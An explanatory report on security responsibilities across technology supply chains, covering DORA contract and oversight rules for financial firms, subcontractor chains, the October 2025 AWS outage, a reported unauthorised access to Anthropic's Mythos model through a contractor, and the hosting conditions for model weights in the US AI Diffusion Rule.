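> The Customer, its appointed auditor or its supervisor may inspect the Services on 30 days' notice. If an inspection would affect other customers, the parties will agree on another form of assurance, such as the Provider's independent audit reports. The Customer will pay the Provider's reasonable costs.

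The second sentence follows Article 30, which gives the parties a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit would affect other clients' rights. A provider with thousands of customers on a shared cloud could argue that almost any audit would do so. Neither the clause nor the article specifies who decides whether other clients' rights are affected, or what happens if the parties can't agree.

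The third sentence is harder to judge. DORA has a rule on the cost of incident help but none on the cost of audits. It forbids other contract terms or policies that limit the effective use of the audit right, so a very high fee could be unlawful. The 30 days' notice could also be unlawful if a supervisor needs access the next day.

A bank or insurer with a contractual right to audit its provider must still arrange the audits. It must decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and which areas to cover. For technically complex services, it must also check that its auditors have the necessary skills. If it never uses the right, the clause gives it no evidence about the provider.

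### The register of information

Every financial firm must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and mark those that support critical or important functions. It must report to its supervisor on new arrangements at least once a year and hand over the full register on request.

Springlex (2024) reproduces the templates that the EU sets for the register. One template lists every contract with a direct provider under a unique reference number, another gives details of each contract, and others follow the supply chain beyond the direct provider. A hypothetical insurer's register might show that its claims system, a critical function, runs on one cloud company's machines under one contract, but it would not show who patches those machines.

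The register therefore records which companies depend on each other, while a responsibility matrix records how they divide the work. Supervisors need registers more than matrices because they can combine thousands of registers. An insurer may see only that it uses a certain data-centre company, but the combined data can show that half its competitors use it too.

Authorities collected the first registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, used them to decide which providers were critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* announced the result on 18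 November 2025.

### Nineteen critical providers

DORA has four criteria for designating a provider as critical: how badly its failure would affect financial services, how important its financial customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through subcontractors counts. A provider that the authorities do not designate can apply for designation.

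The first list had 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the financial data company Bloomberg. *DORA* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, sorts them into the very largest cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

DORA gives each critical provider a lead overseer, the authority whose firms have the most assets among the provider's customers. Banks are so much larger than other financial firms that the EBA leads for all 19 providers, as the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) records. A joint examination team from EU and national authorities assists the EBA, and the providers pay for the oversight through fees.

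The overseer's powers run roughly in this order:

1. It can demand documents, including contracts, audit reports, incident reports and information about the provider's own suppliers.
2. It can summon the provider's representatives for explanations, enter its premises and seal its records.
3. It can make recommendations, for example on the roll-out of patches or on plans to subcontract.
4. It can require a report on what the provider did about them.

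If a provider refuses to hand over information, submit to an inspection or report back, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of annual turnover. A provider with annual turnover of €100 billion would owe up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

The overseer cannot use the penalty to punish a provider for not following its recommendations. If it finds that a cloud company patches its host systems too slowly, for example, it could fine the company for hiding its patch records but not for continuing to patch slowly. A provider has 60 days either to accept a recommendation or to explain why it won't follow it. If the provider doesn't reply, or gives a poor explanation, the overseer normally has to name it in public.

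DORA also puts pressure on providers through their customers. National authorities must tell financial firms about the risks the overseer has identified, and firms must take them into account. As a last resort, an authority can order its firms to suspend the service or end the contract. This is a much heavier threat than the fine, but the authorities must first weigh the disruption it would cause. Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*, a vendor's article citing ECB data, reports that half of all spending on critical outsourcing goes to 30 providers. Ordering dozens of banks to leave one of them could cause the kind of crisis DORA is meant to prevent. DISA has the same difficulty with revoking a military cloud's authorisation.

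The overseer also has less power outside the EU. A critical provider based there must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation for financial firms to keep using it. But the overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and that country's authorities don't object. Risk managers had doubts about this soon after the list of critical providers came out, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

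### The first year of oversight

Much of the early oversight work was organisational. EBA's *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities* (2025) announced a non-binding guide in July 2025, before any provider was on the list. XBRL's *ESAS unveil guide to DORA oversight for critical tech providers* (2025) lists the guide's five activities as designation, yearly risk assessment, in-depth examination, recommendations and follow-up. By the end of 2025 the authorities had set up the examination teams and drafted oversight plans for 2026. Banco de España counted more than 50 authorities from 27 countries in the arrangement and had contributed two full-time supervisors.

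By July 2026 the overseers had taken no enforcement action against a critical provider, according to PwC Legal's *EU supervisors 2025 annual reports* (2026). The providers may have cooperated, or the overseers may have barely started. Outsiders may still find it hard to tell later, because DORA requires the overseer to publish penalties and refusals that a provider has not adequately explained, but not its recommendations.

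The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) breaks down the incidents that began at ICT providers. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) gives a total of 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm, which implies that DORA covers roughly 19,000 firms. Almost a third of the incidents came from failures at third parties. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* states that only 10 percent concerned cybersecurity and names system failures and external events as the main causes.

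GRC Report's *Austria's FMA & OeNB Point to Early Gains One Year Into DORA* puts the share of reported incidents linked to external providers in Austria at almost two-thirds, twice the European figure. The Austrian supervisors may have counted every incident that involved a provider, and the European supervisors only those that started with one. Small Austrian banks may also outsource more. By either figure, providers are involved in enough incidents to justify attention to their contracts.

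*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 3 December that authorities were being urged to act on "poor patching by big tech". The lead overseer can already recommend faster patches, so the dispute will test how much effect its recommendations have.

In October 2026 the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, met firms and consumer groups to discuss DORA and the EU's crypto rules. The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports that participants wanted changes to make the rules practical in daily use.

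### Earlier guidelines and the British regime

Many of DORA's contract terms predate it. The EBA's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing already expected banks to secure audit and termination rights, and EIOPA issued similar guidelines in 2020 for insurers that used cloud services. But a national authority could decline to apply these guidelines if it explained why, and they did not bind providers. They also covered only outsourcing, while DORA covers ICT services generally. In September 2026 the EBA replaced its 2019 text with guidelines on third-party services other than ICT, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

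The UK has a separate regime for what it calls critical third parties, which the Treasury designates and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee. These regulators can make binding rules for designated providers and give them directions, so on paper their powers over a provider's security are stronger than the EU overseer's power to recommend. Financial firms in both systems stay responsible for their own outsourcing. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the EU and UK authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight.

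### Who patches the server?

DORA regulates technical security, including patching, but puts those duties on the financial firm. Article 30 sets out the rights the firm must obtain from its provider, but does not divide the technical work between them.

Suppose a bank runs its payment system on rented virtual machines. In the contract, the provider promises 99.9 percent availability, an appropriate level of security, help after an incident and unrestricted audits, but the contract doesn't specify who patches the guest operating system. The provider assumes that the bank does, as is normal under IaaS, and the bank assumes that its software supplier does. The server therefore goes unpatched, even though the contract has a clause for nearly every row of the table above.

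A strict supervisor could argue that this contract breaks Article 30 because it doesn't allocate the parties' obligations clearly. That is a fair reading, but the article doesn't list the obligations to check, so the bank and its supervisor could both miss the gap. SP 800-53 and the Cloud Controls Matrix at least list patching. The simplest remedy is to attach a responsibility matrix to the contract. The matrix would then be part of the single written document, and a party that neglected a task assigned to it would be in breach.

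DORA does not allocate individual controls between provider and customer, which has some advantages. Financial firms buy everything from raw computing power to market data, and no single matrix would fit all of it. Contract terms also go out of date more slowly than a list of controls. And a matrix without the rights DORA requires can be rather weak, because even if it divides the controls perfectly, a customer with no right to inspect has to trust that the provider is doing its part.

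DORA also covers the customer's responsibilities. Unlike a FedRAMP assessor or a SOC 2 auditor, a bank's supervisor can inspect the bank's own patching, register of ICT contracts and exit plan, and can act if they are poor.

### Can a small firm audit a hyperscale provider?

A credit union with 40 staff formally has the same audit rights over its cloud provider as the largest bank in Europe, but it probably has no one who could assess a virtualisation layer and no money to hire someone. If it asked for changes to the standard addendum, the provider could refuse because it can afford to lose the credit union's business.

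DORA makes a concession only to firms with fewer than 10 staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, so the credit union is too big to qualify. Such a firm can agree to leave the audits to an independent third party that the provider appoints, and can ask that party for information at any time. This is cheap, but it has the same weakness as a SOC 2 report, since the provider picks the auditor.

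Providers also have a reasonable objection. If only a tenth of the roughly 19,000 firms covered by DORA audited the same cloud company once a year, the company would face about 1,900 audits, or seven or eight every working day. Letting that many outsiders into data centres would itself be a security risk.

The usual answer to both problems is a pooled audit, in which several customers share one team of auditors and use its findings. The EBA's 2019 guidelines allowed this, and DORA refers to "a pool of auditors" for complex services. If an audit cost €200,000, twenty small insurers could each pay €10,000 and get a more expert team than any of them could hire alone. The provider would also find it harder to ignore them as a group.

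The pool can examine only what its members have in common, such as the buildings, the host systems and the provider's staff controls. Each insurer still has to check its own settings and guest systems. The members also have to agree on the scope, and a small insurer that uses an unusual service may find that nobody else wants to pay to examine it.

Under direct oversight, the lead overseer can demand records that no customer would ever see, and the credit union learns of the resulting risks from its own supervisor without paying for an audit. For the 19 critical providers, this is probably worth more to a small firm than its own audit rights. A firm whose main supplier is a modest software company that no authority considers critical gets no such help and must rely on its own contract, though a supplier of that size is at least more likely to negotiate.

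### AI developers as critical providers

The list of critical providers may soon include AI developers. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The authorities have set no timetable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the current list.

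Designation would give a public authority the power to inspect a developer's security and to demand information about its host. But the authority's task would be to assess the risk to financial firms. Stealing a copy of a model's weights would not interrupt any bank's service or necessarily expose any bank's data, so the theft might matter little under DORA. Article 30 would also not cover the developer's contract with its host unless one of them was a financial firm.

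A developer could still ask its host for the same terms. Unrestricted audit rights, a fixed price for incident help and notice before data moves would all help protect weights. The exit terms would also need to require proof that the host has destroyed its copies, which DORA's list of contract terms does not mention. The list does require the provider to return the customer's data, which is a bank's main need at exit because it has to keep operating, but a developer would already have its weights.

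## Responsibility along chains of subcontractors

DORA's contract terms cover a bank's or insurer's direct provider, but that provider usually relies on subcontractors, sometimes called fourth parties, with which the customer has no contract. A responsibility matrix with one column for the provider and one for the customer has no column for subcontractors.

### How a duty gets lost

Suppose an insurer buys claims software from a small software company. The software company rents virtual machines from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider keeps some of its machines in a data-centre owner's building. One necessary control is destroying failed disks, which may still hold customers' medical records. The companies' three contracts, invented here, treat it like this:

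| Contract | Entry for "destroy failed disks" | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer and software company | Provider | The software company has no disks and relies on the cloud provider |
| Software company and cloud provider | Provider | The cloud provider's staff lock failed disks in a bin for the building owner to collect |
| Cloud provider and building owner | None; the owner removes "waste" | The owner sends the bin to a recycler, with the disks intact |

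The insurer and the software company are both right to leave shredding the disks to the company below them. But the cloud provider wrongly assumes that the building owner does it, so no one takes responsibility for it. Neither the insurer nor the software company can see the contract that would reveal the mistake.

A single table with a column for each company would show the gap, but someone would have to read all three contracts to fill it in. FedRAMP's stacked authorisations help where each layer has its own approval, but a SOC 2 report that carves out the building owner would leave the owner's part untested.

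Duties that run up the chain can also fail, even when every company meets its deadline. Suppose each contract allows 72 hours to report a break-in, and the building owner discovers one on a Monday morning. If every company takes the full 72 hours, the insurer hears about it on Wednesday of the following week.

### What a financial firm must check first

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which supplements DORA and took effect in July 2025, sets detailed rules for chains of subcontractors. Like the stricter terms in DORA's Article 30, it applies only to services that support a critical or important function.

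The firm must decide before signing whether the provider may subcontract such a service at all. If so, it must first satisfy itself on ten points, which include the following:

- The provider can choose subcontractors competently, identify all those that support the critical function, and give the firm the information it needs about them.
- The provider and the firm both have the skills and money to monitor the risks.
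- The subcontractor gives the firm and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the provider does.
- The firm has assessed what would happen if the subcontractor failed, the risks of its location, and whether the firm depends too heavily on one company.

The firm may use the provider's own assessment of its subcontractors, but it must repeat much of its own from time to time.

The contract must then list the services the provider may subcontract and make the provider responsible for its subcontractors' work. The provider has to monitor them, keep the service running if one fails, and put security standards into its contracts with them. That last duty is the part of the regulation most like a responsibility matrix. In the example, the software company would have to agree security standards with the cloud provider, and disk destruction would be an obvious item to include.

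It is less clear whether the duty reaches the contract between the cloud provider and the building owner, because the wording covers the direct provider and "its subcontractors". The inspection right could also be hard to obtain, since a large cloud provider would have to allow inspections by its customers' customers.

### Notice of changes and the right to leave

Subcontracting arrangements can change after the firm signs the contract, so the provider must give notice of any material change early enough for the firm to assess the risk. The provider may make the change only after the firm approves it or the notice period ends without an objection. The regulation requires a "reasonable" notice period but does not set a number of days.

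If the change carries more risk than the firm will accept, the firm must object before the period ends and ask for modifications. The contract may let the firm terminate in three cases:

1. The provider makes the change despite the objection.
2. The provider makes the change before the notice period ends, without approval.
3. The provider subcontracts a critical service that the contract does not explicitly allow it to subcontract.

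Formally, this gives every customer a veto. But a software company that runs one system for 500 insurers can't easily keep an old data centre open for the one that objects, so it would probably press that insurer to accept the change or leave. Moving a claims system may take a year, so the insurer may well give in. It has more bargaining power before it signs, when it can set the notice period and agree who pays for a move.

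### The monitoring article that the Commission removed

The European Supervisory Authorities sent the Commission a stricter draft in July 2024. Its Article 5 would have required contracts to let a firm monitor the whole supply chain and see contract documents between the provider and its subcontractors, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025 because of that article.

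The Commission objected that monitoring the chain went beyond the supervisors' mandate under DORA, which was to specify what a firm must "determine and assess" when a provider subcontracts. In their March 2025 opinion, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted that removing the article would bring the draft into line with that mandate, and proposed no further amendments.

There were also practical arguments on both sides. Subcontracts contain prices and security details that companies have good reason to keep from their customers' customers, and a small insurer might not have the staff to read them. The draft was also milder than it sounds, since it let firms rely on the provider's information "where appropriate", according to another law firm, Dillon Eustace. But the insurer in the example could have found the missing disk duty only by reading the third contract or asking somebody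 who had.

The Commission was probably right about the mandate, but the final rules are a little awkward as a result. Their preamble still calls it "essential" that firms identify the overall chain, and firms must be able to monitor subcontracting risks, yet they have no guaranteed right to see the subcontracts. The supervisors also reminded firms that DORA still applies. Its Article 29 requires a firm to assess whether a long or complex chain would prevent it from fully monitoring the work. Small firms have less bargaining power, so they will mostly have to trust their provider's account.

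### Ranks in the register

Each firm must record its subcontractors in DORA's register of information. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), the direct provider always has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, their subcontractors rank 3, and so on. The insurer's entries would look roughly like this:

| Rank | Company | Who receives its service |
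|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software company | Left blank, as it serves the insurer directly |
| 2 | Cloud provider | Software company |
| 3 | Building owner | Cloud provider |

All three rows carry the same contract reference number, and each company has a standard identifier, so the combined registers can also show which firms share a building owner. Outside a firm's own corporate group, the register covers only subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a critical service, meaning that their disruption would impair the service's security or continuity, so it would not include the company that cleans the software maker's offices.

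The ranks still don't show who is responsible for a security duty, but firms may add information of their own, and an insurer could attach a responsibility matrix to each rank. In another template, firms enter the date of the last audit of a provider. Receiving the provider's certificates does not count as an audit, and a firm that has never carried one out must enter 31 December 9999.

Luxembourg's financial supervisor also requires a named person in the middle of the chain. The CSSF (2025) distinguishes the cloud provider from the "resource operator", which manages the rented resources through the cloud's control panel and can be the financial firm or an outside company. The operator must appoint a qualified employee as "cloud officer", and a firm that uses an outside operator must know that person's name. In the example, the software company would presumably be the operator, so the insurer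 would at least know whom to ask about the disks.

### How one fault at AWS spread

A firm can also have several providers that all depend on the same company. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted Signal, Slack and Zoom, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* A business that kept Zoom as a backup for Slack could have had both disrupted at once. Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports concerning 3,500 organisations, according to Goodin's *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

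AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to two copies of an automated program that were updating DynamoDB's network address at the same time. DynamoDB is a database service on which other AWS services depend. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. This left the database with no address, so no program could find it.

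Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours in all:

| Time (US Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | Programs lose contact with DynamoDB |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address, but customers cannot start new virtual machines |
| 5:28 am | New machines start again, some without a working network connection |
| 5:30 am | Services that spread traffic among machines begin to fail |
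| 2:20 pm | AWS marks the end of the event |

Virtual machines that were already running kept working. But for about an hour and a half, customers of the data-analysis service Redshift in every AWS region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift was checking those logins in Northern Virginia. AWS called this a defect. A European bank that kept all its data in Frankfurt might not have known that its queries depended on Virginia.

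The register would have helped with only part of this. If a bank had recorded AWS at rank 2 under two critical contracts, it could have seen that both relied on AWS. But the supply-chain template identifies companies, so it would not have shown Redshift's dependence on Virginia, which was inside AWS.

The outage was a failure of availability, and AWS did not blame an outside company for it. It still matters for security, because an administrator who needed to lock out an intruder that night might have had to wait. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel, and nobody could open a support case through the usual channels until 2:40 am.

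### The companies behind frontier computing

AI developers also rent computing power through chains of companies, and stock-market filings reveal some of the links. CoreWeave rents out GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. It reported in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft was its largest customer, accounting for 62 percent of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue. OpenAI, which also uses Microsoft's cloud, signed a contract directly with CoreWeave that month.

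CoreWeave in turn rents space from Core Scientific, a colocation provider, which supplies buildings, power and cooling to companies that install their own machines. Core Scientific reported with its fourth-quarter 2025 results that it had switched on about 350 megawatts for CoreWeave and expected to deliver about 590 by early 2027.

| Link | Company | Public connection to the next link |
|---|---|---|
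| Developer | OpenAI | Uses Microsoft's cloud, and also has a direct contract with CoreWeave |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024 |
| GPU operator | CoreWeave | Takes space and power from Core Scientific |
| Building operator | Core Scientific | End of this chain |

A given model does not necessarily pass through all four companies, since each has other customers or suppliers. The direct contract could matter a good deal for security, because OpenAI can ask CoreWeave for inspection rights under it, whereas for machines reached through Microsoft, OpenAI would depend on the terms Microsoft had obtained.

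The last subcontractor in the chain may consist of several companies. When Core Scientific (2026) announced a proposed $3.3 billion bond issue in April, the guarantors included separate subsidiaries named after Austin, Denton, Dalton, Marble and Muskogee. A matrix that made "Core Scientific" responsible for a site's doors might therefore name the parent when a subsidiary had signed the contract.

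Investors care about power and debt, so companies publish figures on both. The contracts and site procedures would specify who vets the guards, who may open a server cabinet and who destroys failed disks, but companies have good reason to keep those documents private. Outsiders can therefore trace who pays whom, but not which company is responsible for each security control.

### The contractor's access to Mythos

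Developers pass duties to outsiders other than hosts. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group reportedly had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

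The group reportedly got in with the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (The Next Web, 2026). It had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that environment.

The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. They don't establish which duty failed. The contractor may have been careless with its employee's login, or the employee may have broken the contractor's rules. Anthropic may also have had too few checks on how the contractor used the model. If Bloomberg's source was right, the group used Mythos regularly for two weeks without anyone at either company stopping it.

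The contractor was presumably a direct supplier, so rules on long chains of subcontractors would have made little difference. It was also on a separate branch of the supply chain from the companies that run Anthropic's computers, so a matrix between developer and host would have had no row for it. A developer could give each outside evaluator its own row, with one entry for who controls the logins and another for who at the developer watches how the evaluator uses them.

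## Hosting conditions in US export rules

Contracts pass security duties along a supply chain one company at a time, and a duty can be dropped at any step. The US government can impose duties on a host more directly through export licences. It decides who may receive advanced American chips, so it can make a data centre abroad accept security conditions in return for them. In January 2025 it published a rule with a long list of such conditions, which came closer than any other rule to setting out a host's duties for model weights. The government stopped enforcing the rule before any host had to carry out those duties, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

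### How a licence reaches a data centre abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department and unrelated to Germany's BSI, runs US export controls. The controls apply to the product as well as the exporter, so a company may need permission to ship a chip out of the United States, and again to send it to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country.

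Suppose a host in Malaysia wants 10,000 American chips. US officials have no authority to inspect its building, but they can make inspection a condition of the shipment. The host will probably accept, because it cannot easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere and will want more next year. If it breaks a condition, BIS can stop further shipments. The threat is weaker against a host that already has all the chips it needs.

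### Validated data centres

Since 2007 BIS has kept a list of validated end users (VEUs), foreign sites that may receive certain products without a separate licence for each shipment. It opened the list to data centres on 2 October 2024. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to supply:

- a list of its current and potential customers
- its dealings with any organisation under US sanctions or export restrictions
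- its physical security and its rules on which employees can get in, in person or remotely
- its plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff vetting and incidents
- its network design and its suppliers

The applicant also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and its government had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. BIS would then issue a letter with conditions suited to the case. An approved data centre had to report to BIS twice a year.

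A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, plus other agencies where appropriate, decides who is on the list. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the committee's procedures, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to add a company but can remove one by majority vote.

The 2024 programme largely left it to applicants to allocate security work. They described their arrangements to BIS, which could accept or amend them. The application list covers customers, staff, networks and suppliers but does not mention model weights.

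### Where the weights could go

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025. It limited how much computing power most countries could import and, for the first time, put model weights under export control. A new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights on purpose.

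The rule split the data-centre programme into two versions. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could apply for "universal" status, which covered many countries. Most other companies, though not Chinese ones, could apply for "national" status in one country. BIS listed the conditions for both in the 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748.

Paragraph 8 restricted where a validated operator could store or send controlled weights. It worked like this:

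| Location of the facility | Who owns or runs it | Could it hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (an ally on the list) | Any company | Yes |
| Brazil (not on the list) | An American company | Yes, if the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |
| Brazil | A Brazilian company alone | No |
| China or another country under a US arms embargo | Any company | No |

The same three paragraphs also bound the developer. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces a licence exception that let a company from an allied country hold controlled weights in a country such as Brazil without a licence, but only in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. This applied even if the facility had no validated status. A developer that chose a careless host could therefore have broken export law itself, so it had a strong reason to check the host.

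### FedRAMP High and nine more controls

Paragraph 14 set the general standard. The operator's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for US agencies' cloud services, and nine named controls from SP 800-53:

| Control | Subject |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Access according to a person's role |
| AT-2(1) | Security training with practical exercises |
| CA-8(3) | Test break-ins at the building |
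| CM-7(4) | Blocking of banned software |
| CM-11(2) | Software installation by privileged users only |
| IR-4(14) | A security operations centre |
| PE-3(3) | Guards at entrances around the clock |
| PM-3 | Money and staff for security |
| PS-7 | Security requirements for outside companies' staff |

PS-7 is the control most like a responsibility matrix, because it requires an organisation to set out security roles and responsibilities for outside providers. FedRAMP High already included it, so naming it again added no duty.

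The operator also had to rate weights, and the secret techniques for training advanced models, as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199. The first two ratings are easy to justify, since theft breaches confidentiality and sabotage breaches integrity. The availability rating is harder to reconcile with protection against theft, because the usual way to keep data available is to hold spare copies, and each copy could be stolen.

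Some requirements were concrete. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the local government, from seizing the chips.

An assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to attest to compliance every year, and BIS could see the result. The assessor had to have already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP certification at the High level. The paragraph applied to the operator's data centres generally, so the assessment could have included training machines that an ordinary FedRAMP assessment leaves out because no agency uses them.

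### The six-month test

Paragraph 15 was the part written for AI. The operator had to "establish and bear responsibility for" a set of practices, including the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems and the keeping of usage logs. Three more rules applied to controlled weights:

1. The operator had to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
2. It had to review every interface through which somebody could reach the weights, even indirectly, and work out how much data the interface needed to send out. It then had to monitor that rate and enforce it as a limit.
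3. If the permitted rate would let somebody extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could offer access only through a "narrow, well-defined API", meaning a fixed set of requests such as asking the model a question. The operator also had to secure the API against model extraction.

The rate matters because an intruder who has reached the weights still has to transfer them out of the building. The intruder might disguise them as ordinary traffic, but a limit on all traffic through that interface also slows the theft.

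For a 2-terabyte file, the threshold is the file's size divided by the number of seconds in six months:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second, or 127 kilobytes per second

That is slow by the standards of a data centre. The threshold rises in proportion to the file, so a 10-terabyte model would have one of about 634 kilobytes per second. Here is how the test would sort four interfaces to the 2-terabyte model, with invented rates:

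| Interface | Permitted rate | Time to extract the weights | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's text-only login | 5 kilobytes per second | Nearly 13 years | Enforce the limit |
| A feed of monitoring data | 100 kilobytes per second | About seven and a half months | Enforce the limit |
| A chat service with 10,000 people reading answers at once | 2 megabytes per second | About 12 days | Allow only a narrow API |
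| A link for backups | 1 gigabyte per second | About 33 minutes | Allow only a narrow API |

The chat service would fail the six-month limit but could pass by offering only questions and answers, which it already does. The engineer's login would need a strict limit because an engineer can run almost any command. Treating the login more strictly seems right, since an ordinary remote connection with no limit would be a much easier way to steal the weights than the public service.

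The backup link is a problem because its purpose is to move weights. A literal reading would also cover the fast internal connections that load weights from storage into the chips, which every model needs to run. BIS presumably meant interfaces that lead out of the protected system, but the paragraph does not define "interface".

The test also applies to each interface separately. Ten monitoring feeds at 100 kilobytes per second would each pass, but together they could leak the whole file in about 23 days. A thief might also settle for a compressed copy. If rounding the weights halved the file size, a single feed could leak it in under four months. An operator that took the test seriously would have added up the transfer rates of its interfaces and assumed a smaller file, though the rule required neither.

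The rule on dedicated devices has a similar difficulty. It covers where the operator stores the weights, but a running model's weights are also in the chips' memory. A host that let two developers share one machine could argue that it stored nothing there.

### One company answers for several

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made the owner of the chips the applicant. BIS wanted a single applicant, even though it recognised that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the systems and use the computing power. An applicant that could not vouch for everything directly had to name the other companies, and BIS could require it to obtain written assurances from them.

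Suppose a chip owner rents space in somebody else's building abroad and hosts a developer's model there. The duties might have fallen like this:

| Duty | Company that would have to do the work |
|---|---|
| Guard the site (14) | Building owner |
| Arrange the yearly attestation (14) | Chip owner |
| Keep the weights on dedicated devices (15) | Chip owner |
| Limit the data rate of administrators' logins (15) | Chip owner |
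| Limit the data rate of the developer's own API (15) | Developer, which wrote the software |
| Vet people who enter alone (18) | Building owner for guards, chip owner for technicians |

The chip owner would have been accountable to BIS for every row. This has a clear advantage over the chain of contracts behind the unshredded disks, because at least one company would have been liable for any missed duty. The chip owner would also have had good reason to read the building owner's procedures before vouching for them.

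The fifth row is awkward because it would have made the chip owner responsible for an interface that the developer designed and might change every week. The owner could have limited the network connection or required the developer by contract to enforce a limit. Either way, the two companies would have needed their own responsibility matrix to supplement the government's rule.

### Staff, reporting and revocation

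Paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for everybody with access to the data centre or its systems. People allowed inside without an escort faced specific checks. The operator had to exclude anyone on a US sanctions list and any former employee of the government, military or intelligence services of China or other embargoed countries. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. The operator also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

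These checks concerned a person's employers, whereas the Defense Department's rules concern nationality. The checks applied to unescorted access to the data centre, so on a literal reading, an administrator who worked remotely and never entered the building came only under the general vetting plan, which the operator wrote. Microsoft's engineers in China had shown that remote access could matter more than physical access.

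Under paragraph 11, the operator had to tell BIS if it failed to meet any requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. The supplement did not require it to report such failures to the developer whose weights it held. An operator had 30 days to report the theft of chips in transit but had no specific deadline for reporting the theft of weights.

An operator that failed to meet the conditions could lose its validated status, in one country or worldwide. Paragraph 19 also allowed BIS to refuse it chips or export licences, and mentioned other penalties under US law. The government has withdrawn validated status from large companies before. A rule reproduced by FR Tracker removed the Chinese sites of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older list for manufacturers.

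Revocation is a more credible threat than the Defense Department's power to withdraw a cloud authorisation, because the US government does not have to move its own systems when a foreign host loses its chip supply. But a worldwide revocation over one leaky interface would harm all the host's customers, including the developer, who might have nowhere else to run the model, so BIS would probably have kept it for serious or repeated failures.

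### What happened to the rule

Hosts had a year, until January 2026, to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, but they never had to. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's other requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text remained in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's copy still included Supplement No. 10 in late August 2026.

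In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The conditions also restrict passing on weights trained on the exported chips. This restriction is meant to limit what buyers do with models they have made, so it does not protect a developer whose weights are stored on someone else's machines.

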